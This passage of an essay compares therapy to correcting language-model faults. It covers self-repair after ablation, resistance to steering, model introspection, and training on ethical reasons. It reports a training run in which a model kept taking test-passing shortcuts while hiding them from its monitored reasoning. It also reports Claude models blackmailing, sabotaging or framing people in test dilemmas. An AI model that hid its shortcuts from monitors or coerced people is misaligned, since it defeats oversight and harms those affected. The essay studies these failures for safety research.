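A correction can also fail immediately because the rest of the model compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off attention layers in a language model with 7 billion weights and found that later layers partly compensated. They named this effect, also called self-repair, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

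Suppose an early component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later one, which keeps the model from becoming overconfident, subtracts 2. The total is 2. When a researcher switches off the early component, the later one stops subtracting and adds 1 instead. The total has fallen only from 2 to 1, although the missing component had been contributing 4:

compensation = direct contribution − fall in the total = 4 − 1 = 3

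A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the early component hardly mattered. An engineer who switched it off to stop a fault might find that the fault remained. The model developed these back-ups even though its developers had not trained it with parts randomly missing, a common technique that would have encouraged them.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a more visible kind of recovery. They asked five models to explain simple things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated feature. In one case, where the feature represented human body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, with a stray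 reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of the new attempts were better, so it openly recovered in 3.8% of answers. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether size, design or training explains the difference between models, and their measure misses any recovery that a model doesn't make explicit in its answer.

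The model doesn't need to detect the steering to restart its answer. An unsteered model given an answer that began off topic corrected itself more often than the steered model did, so reading the text seems to be enough. The improvement after a restart is harder to explain, because having a relevant passage to continue from accounted for only about half of it. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, so they contribute to the behaviour but are not its only source. Telling the model to get back on track whenever it noticed it was off topic raised restarts to 31.7%.

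For an engineer, 3.8% is a low rate, and these experiments steered models towards nonsense. Steering towards a sensible answer would produce no obvious mistake for the model to detect. Resistance is a greater concern when the engineer steers a model away from something true, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested.

The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that steering will become harder as models improve. Its author tried to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. This worked on smaller models, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers, with more redundancy. The experiment covered only a few questions and used one of the simplest steering methods, and several readers replied that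 better methods might still work on larger models. Still, the experiment is a reason to repeat any steering result on a larger model before relying on it.

### When a correction hides the problem

Google has described a case in which a correction removed the signs of a fault but not the fault itself. Models in training often find shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many also write out their reasoning first, and developers read it to catch these shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

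The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that didn't appear in the model's reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number that did would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but would have missed about four times as many as before.

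This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar pattern in 2025. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

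A therapist can make the same mistake with a patient who drinks. If she shows disapproval whenever he mentions drinking, he may soon stop mentioning it, and she will record an improvement even if he is drinking as much as before.

### Different failures need different knowledge

These corrections failed in different ways, and the knowledge that would have prevented each failure is different too.

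| Failure | What happens after the correction | What would help to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A different problem appears | Knowing what the old problem did for the person |
| Return | The same problem reappears later or elsewhere | Knowing whether the correction erased the old learning or covered it |
| Compensation | Other parts of the system reduce its effect | Knowing which other parts can do the same job |
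| Concealment | The problem continues but its signs disappear | Knowing what the correction rewards |

None of this requires the kind of insight that psychoanalysts thought necessary for a lasting cure. Exposure therapists reduce the return of fear without exploring childhood, and Google's engineers could have foreseen the silence from the way they applied the penalty, without examining activations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach further by trying to measure which training pressures make bad traits more common, so that developers can treat root causes in the training process by changing those pressures.

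Each failure also requires a different test. To find substitution, researchers have to ask about problems they didn't treat. They can detect return only by testing again later, in new settings or after further training. Engineers can find compensation immediately by checking the whole model's behaviour instead of the part they changed.

Concealment is the hardest to find, because the correction has damaged the evidence people normally use. They need a second measure that the correction did not act on, such as the code itself in Google's case. A probe on the model's activations could also work, but only while nobody trains the model against it. Amodei gave the same warning about interpretability tools in general.

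## Does it help if the model itself can say why it misbehaves?

In therapy the patient is supposed to gain the insight, while in most work on models the engineer gains it. But a language model can also answer questions about its own behaviour. If its answers were accurate, an engineer could ask it why it flatters users instead of searching its activations. If the answers also affected its behaviour, they might help correct the fault.

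### How well people explain their own behaviour

People often get the reasons for their own behaviour wrong. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

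Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour by working out a plausible cause from general ideas about why people do things, rather than by observing the actual cause. If so, an outsider with the same ideas should explain a person's behaviour as well as that person can.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people can tell what influences their judgements by having participants judge a job applicant from her file. They varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at the interview, and asked participants how each fact had influenced them. Participants' answers did not match the facts' actual effects on how much they liked her (a correlation of −0.31), but closely matched the effects on how intelligent they thought she was (0.94). Observers who had never seen the file gave nearly the same answers in both cases, so participants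 didn't need to know how they had made their own judgements to give even the accurate answers.

The main later criticism is that position was not the immediate reason for people's choice of stockings. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) revives an argument Smith and Miller made in 1978. People probably looked at the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the last. Since the pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to the one on the far right. If so, people who said they had chosen by quality were describing their rule correctly, and position only determined the order in which they compared the pairs. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks' review adds that people had no good reason to prefer any pair, so asking them for a reason almost invited them to make one up.

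People do much better when they have real reasons to report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between their answers and the weights that best explained their choices was between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the study. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did clearly worse.

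This is encouraging for self-knowledge in general but less so for insight in therapy, which often concerns where a person's reasons came from. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because she thinks it is healthy, but doesn't realize she thinks so because of something her mother once told her. Similarly, a patient may know that he avoids his manager because he expects contempt, but only be guessing when he traces that expectation to his father. Feeling insightful may not be a good guide either, since Morris and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own insight did not predict how accurate they were.

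### What models can report about their behaviour

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, could describe that behaviour even though the training data never described it. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes said, "The code I write is insecure."

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, examined how such self-descriptions change when a model is made misaligned and then realigned. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on data that reversed the effect. The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original and realigned models did.

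Such ratings are easy to collect, so an engineer could use them as a warning sign. But the further training, not the ratings, repaired the models. The ratings also may not reflect self-examination, because training that makes a model talk like a villain could also make it describe itself as one.

Models do much worse at predicting their ordinary behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things such as give in to pushback, misuse a tool or lie under pressure, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Even the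 most advanced models showed this pattern, which Nisbett and Bellows had found in people.

An earlier experiment, by contrast, suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. The two results are compatible if models have some such information but seldom use it without special training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, and also cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements of whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

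### Testing reports about internal states

Researchers can check a self-report more directly if they control what it is supposed to describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by steering Claude models towards a concept, adding a vector for it to their activations. To get the vector for "dust", for example, he recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model he might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

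A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported noticing something before it wrote the word. Otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the layer and strength that worked best. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so its reports didn't just come from a general tendency to agree.

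In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into the model, and it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote, even though the model denied detecting it.

A model like this is more useful when it reports something than when it doesn't. Suppose an engineer injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model reports 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. If it reports a thought, there was one. If it reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection falls only from 50% to

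(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it, and the model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model said it had intended the word. The model seems to use its earlier activations to answer, rather than just making up a plausible story. This can also make its answer wrong, as it did here, since Lindsey had inserted the word himself.

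Later work has extended these findings but has not established how models produce such reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicates the main result in Qwen-32B, a model with public weights, and finds signs of it in two larger models. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes how to train models to report simple internal signals, but does not settle whether models without this training have any special access to their own states.

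Noticing an active concept also doesn't explain a fault. A model that reported "flattery" while flattering a user would not have explained what in its training or weights produced it. Engineers also have tools for the narrower task of reading activations, such as natural language autoencoders, which don't rely on the model's own answers.

### Reasoning correctly and acting on it

Even a model that works out the right thing to do may not do it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a simple game. A model sees several buttons with unknown average rewards and can press one at a time, 50 times in all. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one. A standard rule gives each button a score and picks the highest:

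score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number for that button, so buttons the model has hardly tried get a large bonus. If it has pressed red 19 times for an average of 0.5 and blue once for 0.3, red scores about 1.06 and blue about 2.75, so the rule picks blue. A greedy player would press red again.

The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion weights. The written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases, or about 56% of all decisions, the model made the greedy choice anyway. These models are small and old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones.

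The written reasoning did make some difference. When the two larger models had ten buttons to choose from, they tried about 65% of them if they reasoned in writing first and 25% if they didn't.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to better results. Afterwards the models explored more and the gap between their reasoning and actions narrowed, although they still explored too little.

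A simple explanation for the original gap is that the models' earlier training had not linked correct reasoning firmly enough to the matching action, and practice with rewards strengthened the link. Therapists might compare the gap to merely intellectual insight, but this simpler explanation doesn't involve missing emotions.

### Training a model on reasons

The best evidence that reasons can help correct a model comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it still took these actions.

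| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining the harmful option in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Declining it and discussing the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the examples with reasons, the researchers told a model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote its answers. They then deleted this instruction before training, so that Claude would learn to reason this way without being told to.

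The advice examples are the most impressive because they differ so much from the tests. In the tests, Claude has to act on its own and could do harm, while in the advice examples it only talks to a user who is tempted to break a rule. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. Training on how to behave in dilemmas like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on the broader measures. That is risky because the tests then no longer detect a problem that is still there.

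A likely explanation is that an example of good behaviour fits many different rules. A model trained on an example of not blackmailing an engineer about an affair might learn not to blackmail people, not to mention affairs, or not to coerce people at all. Giving the reason for the behaviour narrows down which rule the model learns. Anthropic has since proposed a method based on the same principle, called model spec midtraining. It trains a model on documents that explain what its developers want and why, before training it on examples of the behaviour.

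In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, learning reasons generalized better than learning examples, and they think combining the two works best. But they didn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The model that wrote the answers with reasons also had instructions to be open and to defer to people, so it may have acted better as well as explained more. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the actions the same and remove only the explanations.

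Giving reasons was also not enough by itself. To make the advice examples, Claude wrote a first answer in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Claude then revised the answer against the relevant part of the constitution. The rate of harmful actions was about 1% with the revision and 19% without it, although the first answers presumably gave reasons too.

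The researchers can't tell whether the trained model declines to blackmail people because of the reasons it gives. After training, it typically listed its options and rejected blackmail as a violation of privacy and of its values. Those reasons could have led to the decision, but the training might instead have changed its behaviour and its explanations separately. In that case, the explanation would be no better as evidence than a shopper's claim to have chosen one of several identical pairs of stockings for its quality.

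### Where the likeness to a patient's insight ends

Claude learned why blackmail is wrong, but not why it had blackmailed people. In therapy, insight means understanding the causes of one's own behavior, and here the engineers had that understanding instead of Claude. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, and that when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from the rest of its training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

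Based on this diagnosis, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They used their explanation of the misbehavior without telling it to the model, much as a therapist can work from a case formulation without sharing it with the patient.

The repaired models' answers also fitted the constitution better when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". This may just mean that the training linked the new material more firmly to the name "Claude" than to the word "you". A therapy patient can similarly recite an insight that she hasn't made her own, but a difference between two sets of answers isn't enough to show that the same thing is happening in the models.

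A patient's insight can also last in a way that a model's self-description can't. If she realizes on Monday that she picks quarrels when she feels ignored, she may remember it on Friday when her partner looks at his phone. When a model gives a user an equally good account of its flattery, that text can influence the rest of the conversation, much as written reasoning helped the Gemma models to explore, but the model's weights stay the same. It will flatter the next user as before unless someone adds the account to its instructions or trains it on the account.

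Training a model on reasons changes its weights, so the effects can last, as with any fine-tuning. But training a model on facts about itself can have side effects. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. A therapist would welcome such a change, because a patient who learns about a pattern usually wants to change it for the better. Training a model on a record of its behaviour could make that behaviour better or worse, so an engineer would have to test the model again.
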